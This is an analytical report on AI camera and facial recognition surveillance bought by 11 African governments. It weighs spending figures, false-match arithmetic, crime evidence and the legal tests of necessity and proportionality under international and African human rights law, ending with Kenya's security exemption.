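# National security justifications and regulatory gaps in African AI surveillance

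## The 2026 report and the camera systems it studied

Smart city surveillance, which vendors also call "safe city" technology, uses networked cameras in public places and software that analyses their images. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify a person, and it is "live" when it does this as people pass the camera. Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) reads the plates of passing vehicles and logs the place and time. Police or other security staff watch and search the results from a command centre, the room and servers where the camera feeds come together. Over roughly the past decade, many African governments have bought such systems, mostly from Chinese companies, usually citing crime and terrorism among their reasons.

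The fullest survey of these purchases is *Smart city surveillance in Africa: Mapping Chinese AI Surveillance Across 11 Countries*, published on 12 March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research body that works in partnership with the University of Sussex. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The researchers concluded that these governments had spent at least $2 billion, that their security reasons did not justify surveillance on this scale, and that the law did little to restrain it.

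### Authors and evidence

Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who directs the Uganda-based policy organisation CIPESA, edited the IDS report. The Open Society Foundation, a philanthropy that supports human rights work, funded it, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The report's authors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, which IDS convenes. The network has 50 members, who are activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries, according to the institute's press release, which the news agency IPS ran as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026).

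Each country has its own chapter, and the authors drew on their experience of the countries they wrote about. The report covers facial and number plate recognition in public places and the analysis of the resulting data in control centres. It largely leaves out phone tapping and spyware, which some of the same governments also use. The authors relied on public accounts for information on spending and looked at court records, among other things, for evidence of results.

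This method works well for establishing what a government bought and which statutes were in force, but less well for establishing what happens inside a command centre. In *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, an interview with the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, Wakabi said that parliaments, civil society and the public rarely know how the systems operate, how police store the data or who has access. The researchers faced the same lack of access, so their findings on purchases and laws are firmer than their findings on use. The editors are also not neutral, since both argue publicly for tighter regulation, and the press release has a sharper tone than the passages of the report that journalists have quoted.

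### The money and the cameras

Published totals vary a little. The press release gives "at least US$2 billion". *Nigeria leads Africa’s $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026) and Tech Digest's *Nigeria leads Africa in AI surveillance spending with $470 million outlay* both put the minimum at $2.1 billion. Roberts later spoke of "nearly $2 billion" in contracts. Readers can check these totals against the country figures that Ozibo took from the IDS report. The last column below shows rounded spending per camera.

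| Country | Spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras, 2025 | US$ per camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | no figure | – |
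| Algeria | no figure | 5,000 | – |
| Rwanda | no figure | 849 | – |
| Sum | 1,926 | 35,542 | – |

The camera counts add up exactly to the published total of 35,542, which excludes Zimbabwe. The dollar figures, available for nine countries, add up to $1.926 billion. Roberts's "nearly $2 billion" fits this sum best, since $2.1 billion is $174 million higher, too large a gap for rounding alone to explain.

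Ozibo also quotes the researchers as writing that the countries studied "have each spent an average of US$240 million", but this figure does not describe all 11 countries. Eleven countries at that rate would have spent $2.64 billion, far above any published total. Nine would have spent $2.16 billion, which is near the higher version of the total, but the nine listed amounts average $214 million. Without Zimbabwe's $10 million, the remaining eight average $239.5 million, which may be where the figure comes from.

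The press release gives four reasons why the real total must be higher. Governments often keep surveillance spending secret, two of the 11 countries had no figures at all, the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the researchers did not study Africa's other 44 countries. The first three reasons mean that the total is too low even for the 11. The fourth concerns the rest of the continent, where other governments have certainly bought similar equipment. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa among the users of Chinese-backed systems. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement the day after the IDS report came out, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, which has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese exports. ADF also reports an estimate by Roberts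 that the African market could reach $10 billion. That figure equals five times $2 billion, as if the other 44 countries spent at the same rate as the 11, and is best read as a rough guess.

However, the sums cover more than cameras. A camera does not cost 30 times as much in Senegal as in Egypt, so the range in the last column must come from differences in what each contract included and how much of the cost was made public. Onyeagoro (2026) noted in *Nigeria Emerges as Africa’s Largest Buyer of Smart City Surveillance Technology* that Nigeria's project also gave the police video conferencing. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how closely a government watches its streets. Egypt, for example, ranks eighth by spending but second by number of cameras.

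The camera counts are also approximate, and some may be old. Kenya's figure for 2025 is 2,000, but President Uhuru Kenyatta, who left office in 2022, had already announced "almost 2000" cameras for Nairobi and Mombasa, according to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, a series by a US privacy organisation. The researchers counted 5,000 cameras in all of Algeria, while AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, describes a deployment of more than 7,400 in Algiers alone. Kenya's network is about to grow. *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government announced cameras and command centres for Nairobi, Mombasa, Nakuru, Nyeri, Kisumu and Eldoret.

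Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied equipment to all 11 countries, often with loans that required the borrower to buy Chinese equipment. According to Ozibo, South Korean and Russian suppliers also each reached three of the countries, suppliers from the United Arab Emirates reached two, and suppliers from the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan each reached one. News reports that attribute the whole $2 billion to Chinese-built technology go slightly further than the press release, which describes the sum as spending on facial recognition and car tracking in the 11 countries.

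### The path of one image

In Nairobi, Huawei and the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom installed more than 1,800 cameras around the city centre. A wireless network carries live footage to a control centre at national police headquarters, where officers watch it and send out first responders, according to the Africa-China Reporting Project. A full smart city system adds automatic matching, links to other databases and long-term storage. A law can set limits at each of these stages, starting before the cameras are switched on.

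A law can require the responsible body to complete an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's rights, before it processes personal data. Personal data is any information that can identify the person it describes, either directly or in combination with other records. The assessment would cover what the cameras are for, whether fewer cameras or a less intrusive method would be enough, and how to prevent misuse. Algeria added this requirement to its data protection law in July 2025. Courts can also order an assessment. EPIC reports that a Kenyan court did so when it halted the rollout of Huduma Namba, a national identity register, and that the government appealed.

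A running camera collects personal data from everyone who passes. A recognisable face counts as personal data, and so does a number plate, because the vehicle register links it to an owner. The data controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data. In a police camera network this is normally the police or a ministry, and a company that only runs the equipment for them is a data processor. The difference matters in Nairobi, where Huawei and Safaricom were responsible for operating and maintaining the system, because a person with a complaint needs to know whether the police, Huawei or Safaricom must answer it.

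The complaint would usually go to the data protection authority, which enforces the data protection law. Algeria's authority is typical. According to the law firm CMS, it receives declarations from those who process data, authorises some kinds of processing and transfers abroad, and handles complaints. It can also impose penalties and order a controller to change or destroy data. Echorouk Online reported that, in a memorandum on workplace cameras, the authority told public and private operators to declare their video surveillance and use the recordings only to protect people and property. Police could face the same two duties for street cameras if the law applies to them.

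The cameras send their pictures to the command centre, often after some of the analysis has been done. *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), by the same law firm, explains that the packages in the IDS report send face, vehicle and location data to the centre in real time. The legal questions at this stage concern security and outside access. Vendors commonly provide training and technical support for years after the sale, so a rule may be needed on what their engineers can see and whether any data may leave the country.

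Facial recognition software then locates a face in the picture and converts its features into a string of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of known people and calculates how similar they are. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator, the system reports a match. A low threshold produces more false matches, and a high one misses more of the people the police are looking for. Even a small error rate can produce many false alerts in a crowd. If the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 10,000, and 100,000 people crossed a junction each day, the police would receive ten false alerts a day from that junction alone.

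The template is biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour that software has processed so that it can identify the person. Many data protection laws treat biometric data as especially sensitive and restrict it more tightly than ordinary video. A legislature could also decide whose faces may go on the comparison list, who approves each entry, and how accurate the software must be.

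In Mauritius, staff had to go through recordings from the earlier police cameras by hand, a step that some other systems lack. The cameras' resolution was too low for what AidData, a US research group that tracks Chinese development finance, calls "intelligent applications". The slowness of manual review was one of the reasons for a second, Chinese-financed project, but it had also protected privacy in practice, since nobody has the time to follow thousands of people through hours of video.

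To put a name to a match, the command centre needs a link to other records. ADF mentions identity registers, administrative files, driving licences and telephone records as possible sources. With a population register behind the cameras, the police can in principle name people whom they never suspected of anything. The South African journalist Heidi Swart says in ADF's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans’ Freedoms* (2026) that the combination "allows you to actually track people as they go about their business". These statements describe what the technology can do, but whether the 11 governments have actually connected such records to their cameras, and which ones, is often secret. Data protection laws usually prohibit using data for a purpose other than the one for which they were collected. That rule would matter most here, for example when the police search photographs that citizens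 gave for identity cards. A law could also require a judge's permission for each search.

A camera network that stores months of sightings can reveal where a person works, worships and sleeps, and whom they meet, while a single sighting shows only that the person was at a certain corner at a certain time. Swart described the result of storage as "an accurate map of a person's movements over time". Limiting how long the police may keep images of people who are not under suspicion would prevent most of this mapping, and logging every search would show who had looked for whom.

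Finally, an officer acts on what the screen shows, by sending a patrol, stopping a car or making an arrest. Legislation can require that a person check the match first, that the accused be told that facial recognition led to the arrest, and that anyone wrongly stopped have a way to get redress. According to ADF, the researchers found that all 11 countries lacked adequate remedies for errors or abuse.

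Many data protection laws exempt national security processing, or the bodies that carry it out, from some or all of their requirements. A broad security exemption can remove most of these safeguards, however strict the rest of the law is. The police may then not have to carry out an impact assessment, file a declaration or answer to the data protection authority.

### The conclusions on law and security

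Accounts of the IDS report differ on how complete the legal gap is. Biometric Update wrote that "almost all" of the countries lack dedicated legislation on public space surveillance, facial recognition or AI. Wakabi told CIVICUS that none of the 11 has a legal framework capable of balancing security needs with fundamental rights, and Ozibo reports the same finding. Both claims can be true, because a country may have a law on surveillance cameras that is too weak to protect those rights.

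Neither statement means that no law applies. Algeria has had a general data protection law since 2018, according to *Personal Data Protection*, an overview by the law firm Gide, and its data protection authority has begun to publish decisions. Such a law can cover cameras without mentioning them if it binds the police and someone enforces it. Roberts's claim that "adequate" regulation is missing is a judgement, which can be tested only country by country, by reading the exemptions and looking for cases in which an authority or a court applied the law to a camera network.

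According to CMS, none of the 11 governments assessed the risks to human rights before introducing its system. This is a serious omission, but not always a breach of the data protection law of the time. The researchers say that smart surveillance has been in place for between five and ten years, and Algeria has only had a duty to carry out impact assessments since 2025. Where the duty came later, the question is whether it applies to cameras that were already running, or at least to new ones.

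Wakabi concludes that surveillance on this scale is not "legal, necessary or proportionate", the terms of the three-part test in human rights law. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. They also pointed to Senegal and Zambia, which bought the systems without facing much of a threat. According to the press release, the two countries have "no terrorist threat or serious crime challenges", while Wakabi told CIVICUS that their terrorism threats were relatively low. Wakabi's description is easier to defend, and it is enough for the argument because a small threat can justify only a limited intrusion.

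Roberts accepts that digital surveillance of terrorists and the most serious criminals can be in the public interest, but he objects to watching everyone else along with them. Governments have seldom justified surveillance on national security grounds alone. Wakabi lists crime prevention, counter-terrorism, modernisation and urban management among the official purposes, and Roberts adds traffic congestion. These mixed purposes matter legally because a security exemption may well cover a camera that the police use against armed groups, but it is much less obvious that it covers the same camera when they use it to catch car thieves or keep traffic moving.

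## The national security justification and the legal test it must pass

Governments give several reasons for their camera networks, and these do not carry equal weight in law. An armed group's campaign against the state is a matter of national security. A government may also have good grounds for using cameras against car theft and traffic jams, but these are not national security matters.

### The reasons governments give

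Terrorism and political killings have prompted some of the purchases. Kenya's government commissioned its Safaricom network in 2014, the year after gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab killed 67 people at the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi. In Uganda, President Yoweri Museveni told parliament in June 2018 that the state would install cameras in towns and along highways, after gunmen had killed a senior police officer in 2017 and, more recently, a member of parliament.

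The usual justification for these systems is fighting ordinary crime, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), a commentary hostile to them. Mutuma (2025), in *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, estimates that at least 14 African states have begun to use smart policing and safe city schemes to monitor citizens and control crime.

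Modernisation is the broadest justification. Kenya's government announced a National Broadband Strategy in 2018 to widen internet access, and the strategy also became the policy framework for smart city technology, according to EPIC. Chinese smart city projects in Africa combine surveillance with traffic management, energy-efficient buildings, waste and water systems and health care, according to CSIS. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* describes the smart city as a model of urban design that uses surveillance to solve old development problems. A minister can therefore present the same contract as policing or as development, depending on the audience.

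The usual starting point for defining national security is the Siracusa Principles, which a group of international lawyers drew up in 1984. They limit the term to protecting the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force, and exclude "merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order". The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted a very similar definition in 2020 in its General Comment No. 37 on peaceful assembly.

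| Stated reason | Is it national security? | Other aim a government could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes, if an armed group threatens the state or its territory | Public order, rights of others |
| Violent crime | Rarely, for example in a campaign of political assassination | Public order, rights of others |
| Petty crime | No | Public order, rights of others |
| Traffic | No | Public order, in the sense of road safety |
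| Modernisation | No | None on its own |

A government that cannot show a national security threat can thus usually cite public order instead. The type of reason affects security exemptions and how much weight a court should give the government's interest, but it does not decide whether the cameras are lawful. For example, catching a bomber can justify more intrusion than catching a driver with an unpaid fine.

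The justification for a surveillance system may also change after it is bought. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the IDS report's chapter on Algeria, observed that systems introduced as smart city projects frequently became the main tools of the security forces, according to CMS. A lawful aim when the contract is signed does not cover every later use. Keeping public order is a legitimate aim under human rights law, but "stability" can also mean silencing critics, which is not a legitimate aim. Marina Rudyak, a professor of Chinese foreign policy at Heidelberg University, told Jeune Afrique that the Chinese government presents the technology as an instrument of stability, within a model in which stability depends on "the absence of social dissent", as ADF reports.

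### The three-part test in international law

Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and entitles everyone to legal protection against it. All 11 countries in the IDS report are parties to the Covenant. Unlike the Covenant's articles on expression and assembly, Article 17 does not list the aims for which a state may restrict the right. The Human Rights Committee instead derived the test from the words "unlawful" and "arbitrary".

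In General Comment No. 16 (1988), the Committee explained that an interference with privacy is unlawful unless a law provides for it, and that the law must specify in detail when officials may interfere. An interference authorised by law can still be arbitrary if it is unreasonable in the particular circumstances. In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), a case about Tasmania's criminal ban on sex between men, the Committee interpreted "reasonable" to mean that any interference with privacy must be proportional to the end sought and necessary in the circumstances of the case. Together, the comment and the decision produce the three-part test: an interference must be lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim.

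Under the first part of the test, a security exemption in a data protection law does not by itself give the police the power to run facial recognition in the street. They need a separate legal basis, and a general duty to prevent crime is a weak one because it does not specify when, where or against whom they may use the software. Even if a statute provides that basis, the second and third parts of the test are needed to guard against abusive laws. CMS reports that Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University warned that new laws could themselves be dangerous, since governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens.

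The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applied the test to mass surveillance in *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* (2014). It placed the burden of proof on the authorities, who must show that the measure is connected to a legitimate aim and has some chance of achieving it. It also rejected the argument that a mass programme is proportionate because it is meant to find only a few dangerous people. It wrote that a search for needles in a haystack should be judged by its effect on the haystack, relative to the harm threatened.

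That report dealt mainly with phone and internet data, but the right to privacy also applies in public places. The Human Rights Committee stated in General Comment No. 37 that people who take part in a public assembly keep their right to privacy, and that facial recognition that can pick out individuals in a crowd may infringe it. A government might still object that nobody has privacy in a public street, but the Committee rejected this view. Its reasoning extends to a person walking to work, because facial recognition could let the state look up that person's name and retrieve last month's journeys, which passers-by could not do.

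### Privacy and the African Charter

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, has no article on privacy. Someone who complains about a camera network to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter, must instead rely on the articles on dignity, liberty and security of the person, expression, association, assembly and movement. Such a case is harder to make when the injury is the recording itself and nobody has been arrested or kept away from a protest.

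Governments can still be held to a right to privacy despite this omission. Articles 60 and 61 of the Charter require the Commission to draw on other international human rights law, which includes Article 17 of the Covenant. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can go further, because its founding protocol allows it to apply any human rights treaty that the state has ratified. The separate African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child expressly protects privacy, but only for children, so adults must rely on other sources for that right.

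The Charter also lacks a general clause on national security. Article 27(2) requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to the rights of others, collective security, morality and common interest, and governments have relied on it to defend restrictions. In *Media Rights Agenda v. Nigeria* (1998), the Commission held that a limit on rights must be strictly proportionate to the advantages sought and absolutely necessary for them. A state that invokes collective security must therefore prove that its restriction meets this test.

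The Commission set out the fullest African statement of the test in its *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019). Principle 9 allows a limitation only if it is prescribed by law, serves a legitimate aim, and is a necessary and proportionate means in a democratic society. The law must be clear, precise, accessible and foreseeable, and must provide for independent oversight and appeal to independent courts. The permitted aims are respect for the rights or reputations of others, and the protection of national security, public order or public health. A government must point to a "pressing and substantial need" and choose the least restrictive means, and the benefit must outweigh the harm.

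These conditions would rule out much of what the IDS researchers described, but the Commission wrote Principle 9 for limits on expression and information, so it applies most directly to cameras when they discourage people from speaking or gathering. Principle 40 recognises everyone's right to privacy, including protection of personal information, but sets no test of its own. Principle 41, which has the strictest rules on surveillance, prohibits the indiscriminate collection of people's communications. It allows targeted surveillance only with safeguards such as a judge's prior authorisation, limits on time and place, later notice to the person concerned and regular independent review. But it covers communications, and camera footage of a person's face is not a communication in the ordinary sense. Lawyers can argue by analogy that a state which may not collect everyone's messages should not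 record everyone's movements, though a government can reply that the Commission could have included cameras in the principle but didn't.

Principle 42, on personal information, applies directly to faces and number plates. It requires processing to be lawful, fair, transparent, in line with the original purpose and not excessive. It also lists the consent of the person concerned, but if consent were always necessary, no police camera could be lawful, since nobody can ask every pedestrian. Wakabi relies partly on the consent requirement when he objects, in the press release that IPS ran, to recording people's faces "without their consent". This objection is weaker than his argument about proportionality, because data protection laws commonly let public bodies process data without consent to carry out their official tasks.

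At its session in Arusha, Tanzania, in October and November 2023, the Commission adopted Resolution 573, on mass surveillance and unlawful targeted surveillance of communications. The Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria called it a landmark. *ACHPR raises concern over mass surveillance* (2024), published by MISA, a southern African media freedom organisation, reports that the Commission reminded states that Principle 41 permits only targeted surveillance. *Africa Commission Resolution A Boon For Fight Against Unlawful Surveillance* (2024), published by CIPESA, which Wakabi directs, welcomed the timing, citing an unprecedented increase in state surveillance. The resolution strengthens the general case against mass monitoring, but its title refers to communications too, so the gap over street cameras remains. In May 2026 the Commission adopted three more digital rights resolutions,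 on online platforms, data rights and information integrity, according to Development Diaries' *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions, Here Are Four Crucial Questions* (2026).

Neither the declaration nor the resolutions bind states as a treaty does. In the declaration's introduction, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights explains that it drew up the text under Article 45 of the Charter, which empowers it to formulate principles on which states "may base their legislation". Lawyers call such texts soft law. *Protecting digital rights through soft law* (Ilori, 2024) examines how African states could put the declaration into practice. A judge in Zambia or Kenya may use it to interpret a constitutional right to privacy, but a police force that ignores it violates a treaty only if it also breaches the Charter or the Covenant.

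### The Malabo Convention and its security exceptions

The African Union has a binding treaty on personal data, the *Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection* (2014), usually called the Malabo Convention. It took nine years to come into force, in June 2023. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes some of the treaty's difficulties to the fact that it covers electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity together, whereas African countries have generally passed separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection.

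Five of the 11 countries (Mauritius, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia) were parties in July 2024, according to an African Union list (2024). Nigeria had signed but not ratified, and Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe had done neither. The five parties account for about half of the spending that the IDS researchers could trace but only about a fifth of the cameras they counted.

For those five, Article 9 of the Malabo Convention covers processing for public security, defence, criminal prosecution and state security, "subject to the exceptions defined by specific provisions of other extant laws". A state can therefore exempt its security services through a domestic statute. "Extant" could refer only to laws that existed when the state joined, or to any law in force at the time of the dispute. On the second reading, a parliament could widen the exception at any time.

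Where no exception applies, Article 10 sets two requirements that matter for cameras. Processing biometric data, linking separate files or using a national identification number needs the data protection authority's authorisation. Processing on the government's behalf for state security, public security or the investigation of crime must follow a legislative or regulatory act, adopted only after the authority has given its advice. A police facial recognition system fits both descriptions, but the drafters did not explain whether it needs the authority's permission or only an act adopted after the authority's advice. The difference is considerable because the authority can refuse permission, but a minister can ignore its advice. The executive may also issue a "regulatory act" without a vote in parliament.

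The remaining principles are familiar from other data protection laws. Controllers must collect data for specific purposes, collect no more than they need, and delete the data when the purpose ends. Article 13 waives consent for tasks in the public interest, which removes the difficulty that Principle 42 creates. Article 14 protects people against decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects of them. A person arrested because of a match could try to use this rule, although the police could reply that an officer made the decision or that identifying someone is not evaluating them. The treaty does not require an impact assessment, so a government could comply with it without ever writing down why it needed the cameras. It would still have to explain that need under Article 17 of the Covenant.

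### Whether the cameras reduce crime

To show necessity, a government must first show that the cameras help. Other writers have restated the IDS finding of "no compelling evidence" with varying strength. Shinn (2026), in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, wrote of "little evidence", which suggests that there is some. Global Voices went further and stated that crime numbers are not decreasing, a claim about the crime rate itself that the IDS finding does not support.

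Nobody has shown that the cameras in the 11 countries work. Showing that they have no effect would require a proper comparison that found no difference between places with cameras and similar places without them. ADF reports that Roberts told Jeune Afrique that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness". Without such measurement, the cameras may have prevented many crimes or none.

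Measuring the cameras' effect on crime would not have been especially difficult. Police could have recorded crime in several districts for a year or two, installed cameras in some of them first, and compared the changes. They would also have had to check whether offenders had moved a few streets away and whether extra patrols had arrived with the cameras. Most of these governments installed their networks in stages, which would have made the comparison easier.

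The best-known figure in favour of the cameras comes from a vendor, Huawei, which publicised a 46 per cent fall in crime in 2015 in the Kenyan areas that its system covered. Hillman and McCalpin (2019), in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a study for CSIS, compared this claim with the Kenyan police's own reports, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi that year. Even the police figure cannot show that the cameras caused the fall, because it compares one year with the year before and has no comparison area to rule out a general decline in crime.

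Court records show that the authorities secured few prosecutions through surveillance footage, according to CMS's summary of the IDS report. This weakens the claim that the cameras are an important tool for convicting criminals, particularly since they have been in use for five to ten years. It is less informative about prevention, because a deterred robbery never leads to a trial. The records may also miss cases in which footage gave detectives a lead but prosecutors then relied on a confession or a witness. Some successful uses will be missing altogether in countries where courts keep patchy records. A government that wanted to rebut the finding could easily publish the number of cases in which footage identified a suspect.

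Better studies exist outside Africa. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations that compared places with cameras to places without them. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras relative to areas without. The effect was largest in car parks, and schemes worked better when staff actively watched the screens and when the cameras came with other measures, such as better lighting. The review found no significant effect on violent crime.

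These results suggest that it would be wrong to assume African cameras have no effect. But the strongest evidence concerns theft of and from cars, which is ordinary policing, and there is no comparable evidence on terrorism, the most ambitious justification governments give. Most of the evaluations took place in Britain and the United States, where police forces have more staff to respond to what an operator sees, and they tested conventional cameras without facial recognition.

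Research on facial recognition itself is thinner and somewhat more favourable. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (Johnson et al., 2024) compared 268 American cities over time and found lower rates of homicide and other serious violence after police adopted the software. Cities that adopt new technology may differ from others in ways that such a comparison cannot fully account for. American police have also mostly used the software to identify a suspect from an existing picture after a crime, which does not require scanning everyone on a street. If the result holds, it supports this less intrusive use as much as it supports a live network, and the African Commission's declaration requires the least restrictive means.

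The three-part test places the burden of proof on the state, so "no evidence of effect" counts against it rather than leaving the question open, as it would in a scientific paper. A government that has recorded the public for years without checking whether this prevents crime has not shown necessity, even if a later study finds that it does. Missing data would be easier to excuse in a short trial with a fixed end date than in a permanent network.

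### A worked example of proportionality

In a hypothetical example, cameras with live facial recognition scan 500,000 faces a day and compare them with a list of wanted people. The software wrongly matches one innocent passer-by in 10,000, which produces about 50 false alerts. It also correctly recognises nine wanted people. Of the about 59 alerts the police receive, nine, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

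An officer who responds to an alert will usually stop the wrong person, because innocent passers-by vastly outnumber wanted people. Over a year, the system would flag innocent people about 18,000 times.

Accuracy varies with the software, the settings and the list. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system of two British police forces in 2023. At the recommended setting, the software recognised 89 per cent of the people on the list who walked past. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. London's Metropolitan Police later reported a far lower false-alert rate in use, with ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. The table below applies these rates to the same imaginary city and keeps the nine correct matches constant, although a shorter list would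 normally produce fewer of them.

| False match rate | False alerts a day | All alerts a day | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 (laboratory test, list of 10,000) | 83 | 92 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 (illustration) | 50 | 59 | 15% |
| 1 in 60,000 (laboratory test, list of 1,000) | 8 | 17 | 52% |
| About 1 in 315,000 (London, 2024–25) | 2 | 11 | 85% |

The software compares each passer-by with every face on the list, so each added face is another chance of error. In the laboratory test, a list ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches. A legal limit on who may go on the list therefore protects everyone who is not on it. Connecting the cameras to a population register would lengthen the list and make false matches more common.

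The British figures may also overstate how accurate the software would be for an African police force. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested many companies' software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and found, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, that false matches were often most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training images affect accuracy. Developers have improved their products since then, but the concern remains. Eight of London's ten false alerts involved Black people, although ten cases are too few to establish a rate. The Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*, an earlier opinion piece about Ghana's cameras, also raised concerns about bias by skin colour. A buyer in Kampala or Dakar would need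 a test on local faces, in local light and with the cameras installed there.

More accurate software would not by itself make the system proportionate. At London's error rate, the police would trouble only two innocent people a day, but the cameras would still scan half a million faces to find nine. Much depends on who the nine are and what happens to the other records. If they are suspects in a planned bombing, and the system deletes everyone else's template within seconds, a court might accept the scanning, at least for a limited time and place. If they owe traffic fines and the police keep every sighting for a year, nine matches could hardly justify it. Roberts writes in *Surveillance Law in Africa* that the purpose of surveillance law is to keep surveillance narrowly targeted on people suspected of the most serious crimes. Scanning half a million people could not meet that standard, even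 if the nine were such suspects.

### Countries that face little threat

Senegal and Zambia face low terrorism threats, which weakens the case that their cameras are proportionate. In the interview with CIVICUS, which IPS (2026) also carried, Wakabi said that the two governments' heavy investment despite the low threats "calls into question the stated security rationale".

The press release's stronger claim, that neither country has a terrorist threat, does not fit Senegal well. Senegal borders Mali, where the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM attacked several towns in July 2025, including Diboli, on the Senegalese border. Southern Senegal has also had a low-level separatist conflict since 1982. A government can prepare for an attack before one happens, but these dangers more readily justify measures at the border, at airports and around likely targets than general monitoring of a city's streets.

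A low threat of terrorism is also no argument against cameras that a government bought to deal with robbery or road accidents. The government could concede the point about terrorism and defend the system as ordinary policing. It would then have to produce evidence on robbery and accidents, and would find it harder to justify a national security exemption for the police. The argument from low threat is most useful here, because it stops a government from citing terrorism to avoid oversight while citing traffic to show that the cameras are useful.

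CMS questioned the "true purpose" of the surveillance because the threat was low. But a weak security case does not prove that officials planned to suppress opposition. They may have wanted a modern-looking capital, or accepted a package because a lender offered to finance it. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), also by Jili, attributes the spread of these tools to both Chinese supply and African demand. Direct evidence of how the police used the cameras is a better guide to their purpose than the level of threat.

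The size of the two networks also matters. Biometric Update summarised the researchers' view that surveillance in many cases far exceeds the actual or perceived threat, but they counted only 500 smart cameras in Senegal and 1,600 in Zambia, against 10,000 in Nigeria. Senegal's system may be wasteful without being especially intrusive if its cameras watch a few ministries and junctions and keep recordings for a week, but the small number is much less reassuring if they feed a searchable archive of faces.

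A serious threat does not automatically justify a surveillance network. Nigeria has fought the jihadist group Boko Haram and its offshoots since 2009, mainly in the north-east, and Mozambique has faced an insurgency in its northernmost province, Cabo Delgado, since 2017. The two capitals, Abuja and Maputo, are far from the main fighting. Abuja has also suffered bombings, including an attack on the UN building in 2011, so cameras there could still serve a security purpose. Maputo is more than 1,500 kilometres from Cabo Delgado, and Mozambique's government would need to show a danger in the capital itself. According to the press release that IPS ran, the researchers found smart cameras in Mozambique in places where the political opposition is concentrated, a pattern that the insurgency does not explain.

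## Kenya: a data protection law with an exemption for security bodies

Kenya has not joined the Malabo Convention, but its data protection law requires more of camera operators than the treaty does. Anyone who plans to monitor public places on a large scale must first write an impact assessment and send it to an independent regulator. However, the law exempts data processing necessary for national security, and the regulations made under it treat ordinary police work as national security. How far this exemption reaches began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the government announced that it would connect cameras in six cities to the national identity register.

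### The old police network and the new project

Safaricom and Huawei built a network for the police in Nairobi and Mombasa under a 2014 contract worth KSh14.9 billion. Huawei has said the system linked 1,800 cameras to 195 police stations and 7,600 officers. It had been running for about four years when Kenya's data protection law took effect, so the police had no statutory duty to assess its effect on privacy when they started it.

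The network seems less advanced than its reputation suggests. *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First* (Kamau, 2026) reports a television interview with Kipchumba Murkomen, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for the interior. Murkomen said that investigators often go through footage by hand and then share pictures of suspects with the public, because Kenya has no central system for matching footage with identity records. If so, the 2,000 Kenyan cameras that the IDS researchers counted as "smart" cannot yet identify people on their own.

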